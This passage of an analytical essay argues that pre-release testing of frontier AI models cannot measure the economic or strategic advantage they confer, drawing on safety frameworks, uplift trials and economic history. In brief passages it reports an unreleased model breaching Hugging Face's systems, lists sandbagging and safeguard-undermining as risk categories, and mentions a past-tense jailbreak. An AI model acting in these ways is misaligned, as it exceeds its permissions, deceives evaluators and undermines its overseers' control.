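# Why economic and strategic advantage from AI models resists measurement before release

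## What is tested before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new ones for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Testers check, for instance, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended computer network without human direction. If the results are bad enough, the company's own rules require it to add safeguards or stop.

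A new model can also change who is rich and who is powerful. There is a serious argument that a company cannot know before release how much economic or political power a model will confer, or on whom. Researchers can estimate how much a model helps an attacker by comparing people who have it with people who don't. But its effect on a market or an election depends on who adopts it, how they build it into their work and what their rivals do in the meantime, and most of that has not happened when the model is tested.

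Economic advantage here means a gain in output, cost or market position that one firm or country has over others because of AI. For example, a law firm might use AI to draft contracts at half its competitors' cost. Strategic advantage means a gain in one actor's ability to influence, coerce or resist others because of AI, such as when a government can read a rival's diplomatic traffic and the rival cannot do the same. Both terms are comparative, so if every law firm halved its costs in the same month, clients would get cheaper contracts but no firm would gain an advantage.

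A developer needs to know more in advance for an open-weight release than for a hosted one. In a hosted release, people use the model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can observe use and can limit it or withdraw the model after discovering a mistake. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (its "weights"). Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it to correct a mistake.

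Hosting also lets a developer choose who gets a model first, and so give some customers an advantage more or less deliberately. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. OpenAI knows who the customers are and roughly what the model can find, but it would struggle to measure how far ahead of everyone else they are now or how long their lead will last, especially as Mozilla has already begun to release fixes.

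### How developers choose what to test

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests and what safeguards each result requires. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen companies have since written their own. The core of a framework is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt.

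Developers arrive at these thresholds through threat modeling, a method from computer security and defense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members of this industry body do it. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how a model could contribute. Or they may start from something a model can do and ask who might abuse it. They then work out the steps that lead from the ability to the harm, including the attacker, the tasks and the other tools involved. The result is a short list of abilities to test for.

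OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) spells out the rules of selection. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for each covered release and prepares safeguards against, if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
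3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

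To apply the second criterion, OpenAI only has to measure a capability that moves with the potential for harm, not the harm itself or its probability. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure is a proxy, something that can be measured now and used as evidence about something that can't. The third criterion sets a very high threshold. For comparison, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

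OpenAI sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and under the framework's guidelines OpenAI halts development until it has specified those safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to the risk compared with existing tools such as search engines; the impact could be severe and large in scale (it mentions tens of billions of dollars); there is a credible pathway to extreme harm; and the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible. These match four of OpenAI's five criteria fairly closely, but the Forum omits the fifth, measurability.

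A risk can evidently be included in a framework even when it is hard to measure. The Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. It also counts dangerous autonomous behavior among the risks that belong in a framework, while acknowledging that there is no established way to assess it.

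### What the criteria leave in and out

Three capabilities meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The biological and cyber thresholds concern help the model gives attackers, or attacks it carries out by itself. For example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

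Unlike the other capabilities OpenAI's framework tracks, self-improvement is one of the main sources of advantage. It is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, and a company whose research runs faster than its competitors' has an economic advantage over them, perhaps eventually a strategic one. But OpenAI's stated reason for tracking it is that new capabilities and risks would arrive faster than the company's oversight could deal with them, up to and including a loss of human control. A model that sped up research only at OpenAI could therefore sit at the same threshold as one that sped it up equally at every laboratory in the world, even though only the first would give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

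Below the Tracked Categories come five "Research Categories", for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm:

- acting over long periods without human direction;
- deliberately underperforming in tests;
- surviving and replicating independently;
- undermining safeguards;
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

No threshold in either group concerns jobs, market share, the balance of power between states or a government's power over its citizens. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now handles persuasion, the nearest thing to a political capability, outside the framework.

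It returns in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The bar for harm is far lower here, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. The list of risks is also wider and includes "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI divides the other three risks on the list (cyber offense, weapons, loss of control) into tiers of capability, but not manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before release.

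That may well be right for a hosted model, but the plan is weak for an open-weight model because the developer has no servers to monitor.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that the frameworks of all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behavior, which includes self-improvement. Economic and political effects were not among the domains where the Forum saw consensus emerging. Individual companies may still have thresholds for these effects, since members can go beyond the common ground and often revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, added a new class of "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026. A 2025 survey therefore cannot establish whether the current frameworks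 at Google or Anthropic contain an economic or political threshold.

### Why advantage is missing

OpenAI's criteria suggest that advantage may have been omitted because it is too hard to measure or because it is not in itself a harm. Both explanations are inferences.

Suppose a new model lets one accounting software company automate most of what its competitors sell, and the competitors lose $200 billion in revenue over five years. This is plausible enough. The loss is about large enough to count as "severe", but OpenAI's definition refers to economic damage, and customers who now pay less for bookkeeping would be unlikely to call that damage. The outcome is not obviously net new, since companies have long driven competitors out of business with better products. It is also not instantaneous, because governments would have five years to respond with taxes, unemployment insurance or competition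 law. No test of the model before release would have identified this company as the winner.

The case for tracking economic advantage fails on measurability, but it is also weak on other criteria. OpenAI's Research Categories also suggest that measurement is not the only obstacle, because they include capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure well. Nuclear weapons are on that list even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. If economic advantage were untracked only because it is hard to measure, it would probably be on the list too, but it is not.

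AI models sell largely because they make customers more productive, so a rule that blocked a release once that gain grew large enough would forbid the most successful products. The Frontier Model Forum makes a point that also weighs against such a rule: different jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks in existing frameworks, while cultural factors may shape how people see other kinds of AI risk. For example, people broadly agree that a nerve-gas attack is wrong, but many would defend a company that undercuts its rivals.

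This explanation would also apply to the ability to find security flaws, which is not in itself a harm and which defenders need as much as attackers do, yet OpenAI tracks that ability. Cyber capability differs because it can lead to an attack, an identifiable event that almost everyone would call a harm. Economic advantage usually leads to no such event. The same change is a loss to the competitor and a gain to the winner, and it may also benefit customers. Without an agreed harm, nobody can complete a threat model, and without a threat model, nobody can say which capability to test. The second explanation is therefore more fundamental for economic advantage, and the difficulty of measurement partly follows from it.

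Strategic advantage, by contrast, goes untested mainly because it is hard to measure. For example, a government could use a model to do the work of ten thousand censors whose loyalty it would otherwise have had to buy. Most people outside that government would call this a harm, and it could be very difficult to reverse, which is the concern of the fifth criterion. OpenAI's governance framework names the undermining of democratic processes as a risk, but its Preparedness Framework measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, and a silenced press has no obvious value in any of these. Nor does anyone have a test of the model that closely tracks such an outcome.

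### OpenAI's unfinished revision

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* connects the announcement with two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The accompanying changes Axios lists are about monitoring, security and earlier safeguards.

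OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity is one of the three areas in which OpenAI says it has mature tests. If a developer can misjudge a model there, there is little reason to trust its guesses about markets and governments, which it makes without such tests.

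OpenAI's announcements and press coverage showed no newer version by early December 2026, so version 2, dated April 15, 2025, remains in force. OpenAI still uses its levels. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the company's page on version 2. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, after rating its previous cyber model High.

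OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that all frontier developers adopt shared thresholds on general capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI writes that commercial competition helps prevent the concentration of power, so the proposal relies on rivalry between companies, rather than tests, to address that problem. OpenAI also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, but doesn't quantify the effect.

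A developer could check a perplexity threshold before release, but it would be a worse guide to advantage than what OpenAI uses now. A biology test at least concerns something specific that a particular kind of person might do with the model. Perplexity is the same for every firm that rents the model, although one firm may double its profits with it and another may cancel its subscription.

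## How controlled studies measure misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's success at a harmful task that comes from having the model, compared with having only the tools otherwise available. To put a number on it, imagine that the same person attempts the same task in two copies of the world, which differ only in whether she has the model. Call her result with the model Y₁ and her result without it Y₀. The uplift for a group of people is then:

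uplift = average of (Y₁ − Y₀)

When the result is either success or failure, uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 30% of a group would succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates instead, which here is 1.5.

Researchers cannot fairly compare one person's results with and without the model, because the second attempt benefits from practice. Instead, they recruit a group of people and randomly assign who gets the model, so that the two groups are similar on average in talent, patience and education, and also in traits that nobody recorded. Any gap between the groups' success rates should then come from access to the model or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a gap luck would plausibly produce. The comparison would be much weaker if people chose whether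 to use the model, since those who are keen to try it may also be better at the task.

Controlled studies work for biological misuse because researchers can fix the task, recruit a known type of user and define success in advance. It also helps that one novice's success at growing cells doesn't depend on how many other novices have the model, whereas a law firm's gain from AI depends heavily on what its competitors have, an effect statisticians call interference. Researchers use the same design to study persuasion and programmers' productivity.

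Safety frameworks also specify the type of user. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all six member companies had a threshold for models that significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. OpenAI measured this help against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever was publicly available at the time. The choice of baseline matters because Y₀ rises as ordinary tools improve, so a new model could give a novice almost no help beyond last year's tools but a great deal beyond those of 2021. The companies also had not agreed on how much help is "significant".

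### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

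An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group that could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and received a goal for each task but no instructions.

Most of the design is meant to keep the two groups comparable. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before the assignment. The groups worked in separate rooms, on laptops that blocked email and messaging, and the internet group's laptops also blocked AI tools. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants knew which group they were in, and nobody has found a way to prevent this because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

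Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The main result of the eight-week trial therefore depends on only nine people, and one more success in the group with models would have given each group five.

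The estimated uplift is therefore slightly negative, at about −1.4 percentage points, but very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly, this means the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three quarters to more than doubling them.

The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

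Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence) and an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. Pooling is a sensible way to get more out of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a measure they had committed to in advance. The models probably helped a little and probably did not triple a novice's chances at a typical task.

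### How many people would have been enough

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group give 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than planned, and the researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

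Suppose that a model really does double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part.

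The number of participants needed depends on how strict the test is. About 250 per group would be enough for the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 540 per group.

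With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13 for the researchers' test to find a significant difference. A model that doubled the success rate would have produced about ten, too few to reach significance.

A trial with 320 people per group on the same schedule would take about 100,000 hours of paid participant time. Few studies are close to that size. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The median study discussed in the interviews had 110 participants. That can be enough when experts grade everyone's work on a scale, because every participant then contributes information, but it is far too few when success is rare and the effect is modest.

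Some researchers would rather stop designing uplift studies around statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes work on a test protocol with volunteers, argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. It reasons that regulators and designers do not currently face go/no-go decisions that need a single answer. That may be true of regulators, but developers face such a decision each time they judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Detailed description would help a developer understand how a model assists people, but it can't replace an estimate of how much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, takes the more modest position that developers should say what a small study could and could not have detected. That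 would at least stop readers from taking "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

### Testing a model by itself

Some tests need no human participants. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take human professionals 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

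AISI can repeat a test like this whenever a new model appears. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

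This is a test of capability rather than uplift, because it has no comparison group of attackers working without the model. That matters less when the model does nearly all the work, since an unskilled attacker's Y₀ would be close to zero. The larger problem is that the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

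### What developers can know before release

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the researchers published in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody in the trial had used. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Capabilities in biology may well improve at a different speed, but a trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish will usually have tested a model that its developer has since replaced. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also point out that, unlike a multiple-choice test, a trial can't be rerun on a newer model without recruiting participants again.

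Developers therefore rely on easier proxy tests for misuse too. The easiest to run is a written exam for the model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even though they had o3 and other models of its generation.

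A study with human participants still leaves a gap between test scores and laboratory results if the participants work only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were largely of the same generation as in the laboratory trial. The study has weaknesses, including that ten participants alternated between the two conditions instead of being randomly assigned. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also rightly warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies, since answering a question accurately is not the same as completing an experiment. That limit is a problem for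 developers, who need such comparisons to predict laboratory results from cheap tests.

A developer can run a large controlled study before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on an unreleased model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. More than 2,000 people registered, and the final sample was 527 usable participants, who wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. One group used a search engine, another used the model, and a third wrote a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

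Amazon's threshold required the model to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure of quality, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. The model crossed that threshold only for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filters and tested it again, and the new version stayed below the threshold.

The same study shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the model did not produce material uplift in that field, probably because people with a search engine could find much of the same information.

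Amazon's researchers balanced the groups by people's previous experience with language models. Unless assignment was otherwise random, this is a weaker safeguard than full randomization. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study relied on an expert's guess about whether a plan would work. Hong and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such guesses with caution, because experts overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory.

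Outsiders often can't check this work either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that only Anthropic runs expert uplift trials in biology, and that these trials follow no common standard and can't be replicated by anyone else.

### From a laboratory result to real harm

Even a perfect trial would leave most of the argument about harm untested. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises. An attacker would have to find the money and equipment, combine the steps, avoid the police and release the weapon. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that help with information may not be enough to overcome obstacles like these, and recommends using its threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

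Expected harm is roughly the number of people who attempt an attack, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a success would do. An uplift trial provides evidence about part of the second factor, the chance of success. A developer relies on its threat model for the rest. If the threat model is wrong, even a precise estimate of uplift could mislead the developer about the expected harm.

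A study's estimate of uplift could be wrong because its participants differ from real attackers. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students. Real attackers may have more patience, money or help, and they may get better at using AI over the years that a model stays available. An average for novices is also very little evidence of how much a model would help a state program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that such a program may gain less in relative terms, because it already has experts and equipment, but that even a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

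To keep a study manageable, researchers have to choose one way of carrying out an attack. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stresses that finding no uplift for that method doesn't rule out uplift for others.

In cybersecurity, misuse uplift also depends on how many other people use the model, much as economic advantage does. An attacker is less likely to succeed if defenders have already used the same model to find and fix the flaw, as Mozilla began to do with Firefox. AISI can measure whether a model gets through a fixed network, but a real network may have changed by the time an attacker reaches it.

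Misuse is still easier to measure than economic or strategic advantage, but mainly at one step in the chain that leads to harm. Researchers can specify what to measure, the change in a novice's chance of completing a specific task, and a trial of about 640 people would probably detect a doubling of that chance. No trial, however large, could show which accounting company will gain most from a model that nobody has adopted yet. At release, though, a developer is likely to have exam scores, graded plans and simulated attacks, and it must use its own judgment to estimate harm from these.

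## Why advantage depends on more than the model

The argument that nobody can measure economic or strategic advantage before a model's release has three premises:

1. A pre-release test observes a model under conditions that the tester sets.
2. Advantage is a difference between actors, and a model produces it only together with adoption, integration and rivals' responses.
3. Nobody knows those other factors before release, and the release itself changes them.

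If all three are true, no pre-release test measures advantage. Adoption here means the decision to use a model and the extent of that use. Integration means the changes in workflow, data access, staffing and responsibility that make a model useful inside an organization.

The argument rules out measuring an advantage before release, but a developer might still be able to forecast one. Insurers predict next year's car accidents well enough to set premiums, even though they can't measure them yet. Whether a developer can do the same depends mainly on the third premise, because a developer that knew who would adopt a model, and how, could combine that knowledge with its test results to make a forecast.

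### What a tester controls

The first premise roughly describes how testing works. A tester chooses the tasks, tools, time limit and marking scheme, and keeps them the same so that results are comparable.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It gives three causes. First, many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behavior in real use. In one study the report cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they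 scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testers can't anticipate every way in which a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

All three causes concern how a model behaves. A developer that eliminated them would know exactly how well its model drafts contracts for lawyers with real clients. It still wouldn't know which law firms would buy the model or what their competitors would do. A developer that wants to predict advantage therefore has to use test scores to predict performance in real use, and then use that performance to predict a firm's position relative to other firms.

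*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates first-order effects (a system's immediate outputs) from second-order effects (the longer-term results of using it) and third-order effects (broader changes in society). It classifies benchmarking as a way to study first-order effects only. To learn how productivity gains will change employment, researchers need to study people using the technology, in the laboratory or at work.

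However, developers do more than run benchmarks. Their staff also use new models before release for unscripted work with real consequences, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. If this use counts as a test, the first premise is false.

The objection holds only for the developer. A company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research may gain an advantage before release, and it is best placed to measure that advantage. But no rival has the model yet, so the company learns nothing about what happens when rivals get it.

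A developer is also an unusual adopter of AI. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of an economics workshop, describes research by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli on French firms. Those that build their own AI tools tend to be larger and newer than those that buy them, and the builders see a productivity gain. A frontier developer is an extreme case of a builder, so a bank that buys its AI may not see the same gain.

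Developers can also pilot a model in customers' workplaces. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, value such pilots but note that the findings are rarely collected in a common format, which makes them hard to compare. They describe a workplace study in which employees with generative AI took on a wider range of tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. Managers who had seen only capability scores might have expected the tools to save time. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own testing forum as the remedy, but their complaint is reasonable. Even with a common format, pilots would still be limited because they measure the effect on a few customers while most of their competitors don't have the model.

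### One firm with the model, then ten

Suppose ten equal firms each hold 10% of a market. A developer runs a trial in which one firm receives a new model, and that firm's share rises to 19% while the other nine fall to 9% each. The trial is well run and the gain is real. The developer then releases the model, all ten firms adopt it, and each firm's share returns to 10%.

In this market, a firm's result with the model (Y₁) depends on how many competitors also have the model, so there is no single Y₁ to measure. This is called interference, and the formula for uplift, the average of Y₁ − Y₀, doesn't allow for it.

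A simple rule reproduces these numbers. Customers find a firm with the model 19/9 times (about 2.1 times) as attractive as a firm without it, and the firms divide the market in proportion to their attractiveness. If n of the ten firms have the model, then:

share of a firm with the model = 19 ÷ (90 + 10n)

share of a firm without it = 9 ÷ (90 + 10n)

| Firms with the model | Share of each firm with it | Share of each firm without it |
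|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| 9 | 10.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

If a researcher gave the model to five of the ten firms, chosen at random, each of the five would hold 7.1 percentage points more of the market than each of the other five. That figure is accurate for comparing firms in a market where half of them have the model. But a general release would not change any firm's share, so the figure would be a bad prediction of the effect of a release on market share.

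Firms still have a strong incentive to adopt the model, even though each ends up where it started once all of them have it. When nine firms have it, the tenth holds only 5%, and adopting it brings that firm back to 10%. A developer could therefore see strong sales and loyal customers in a market where no firm has gained an advantage over the others.

Customers may still gain. If the model cuts the cost of serving a client from $100 to $80, and competition forces the firms to pass on the saving, each client pays $20 less. If the firms compete weakly on price, they may keep most of the $20 as profit. Each firm has 10% of the market in both cases, so market shares alone would not show how large the model's effect was or who benefited.

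Real markets may not return to equal shares. A firm that holds 19% for two years could use the profits to buy a competitor or sign its clients to long contracts, and its lead might then last even after every firm has the model. To predict this, a developer would need to know how quickly the other nine firms will respond, which it can't learn from a trial with one firm.

### Factories that kept their shafts

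Firms that adopt the same model at the same time can get very different results, depending on how they reorganize their work. Economists often illustrate this with the electrification of American factories. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

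In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) recounts how, between 1880 and 1930, manufacturers replaced this arrangement with electric motors on individual machines. Many spent years at a halfway stage called group drive, in which one electric motor turned a shaft that drove several machines. These factories had electricity but kept their shafts and much of their old layout.

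The bigger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. As David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so companies could build lighter factories on a single floor. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them and change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

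For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. That rate rose to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Manufacturers had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and many would have lost money by replacing them early. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until the second half of the 1910s.

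David and Wright warn against giving electricity all the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to use labor well while they were rebuilding their factories. Because the two changes overlapped, electrification is weak evidence for how long any other technology will take to pay off. It is better evidence that the delay depends on conditions outside the technology, such as immigration law, which measurements of the technology itself don't reveal.

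The engineer couldn't have predicted who would gain the most either. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Ford was deliberately open about the engineering of its assembly lines, which helped the method spread quickly among other manufacturers.

### Why early figures can mislead

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) models how official statistics can mismeasure the effect of a technology like AI even after firms have adopted it. This happens because those firms also have to invest in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new procedures and training.

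Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its workflow around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have produced something valuable that nobody counts. Two years later, all 100 workers use the new workflow and produce 130 units. Measured productivity growth is now too high, because part of the output comes from an earlier investment that was missing from the accounts. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

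Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures. The idea of hidden investment is also convenient for anyone selling AI, because it offers an explanation for a fall in productivity after a firm buys a model. The fall may instead mean that the purchase was a mistake, and for the first few years the two cases can look the same.

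Integration also favors some firms over others because much of its cost is fixed. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that wants a chatbot to replace its customer service staff. The bank first has to train a model further on its own data and arrange the computing power to run it. Suppose this costs $500,000 and the chatbot saves $2 per inquiry. A bank with a million inquiries would gain $1.5 million, while one with 100,000 would lose $300,000. Because the chatbot performs equally well at both banks, a test of the model would not reveal this difference. Banks can reduce the fixed cost by renting computing power as they need it, but they still have to prepare the data.

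### A model that needs no integration

Future models may not need much integration. A model that could do a remote worker's entire job could read the employee handbook, join video calls, use the same software as everyone else and send questions to its manager. Factories needed new buildings to get the most from electric motors, but a company could start using this model by giving it a login and the previous employee's task list.

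Such a model would seriously weaken the second premise's claim about integration. If companies could replace workers without reorganizing, a test covering whole jobs would be much better evidence of labor substitution than current tests are. Companies would still have to decide what data the model may see and who is responsible for its mistakes, but they already make these decisions for new employees, and doing so rarely causes long delays.

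If models were easy to integrate, rivals' responses would matter more. If one company can replace its support staff in a week, so can its competitors, and its lead may last little more than a week. Advantage would then depend more on who gets access first, what they pay and how much computing power they can obtain. The developer could better predict what would happen to support staff, but perhaps not which company would come out ahead.

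### What release changes

Firms may put off adopting even a clearly useful AI model because they expect a better one soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait.

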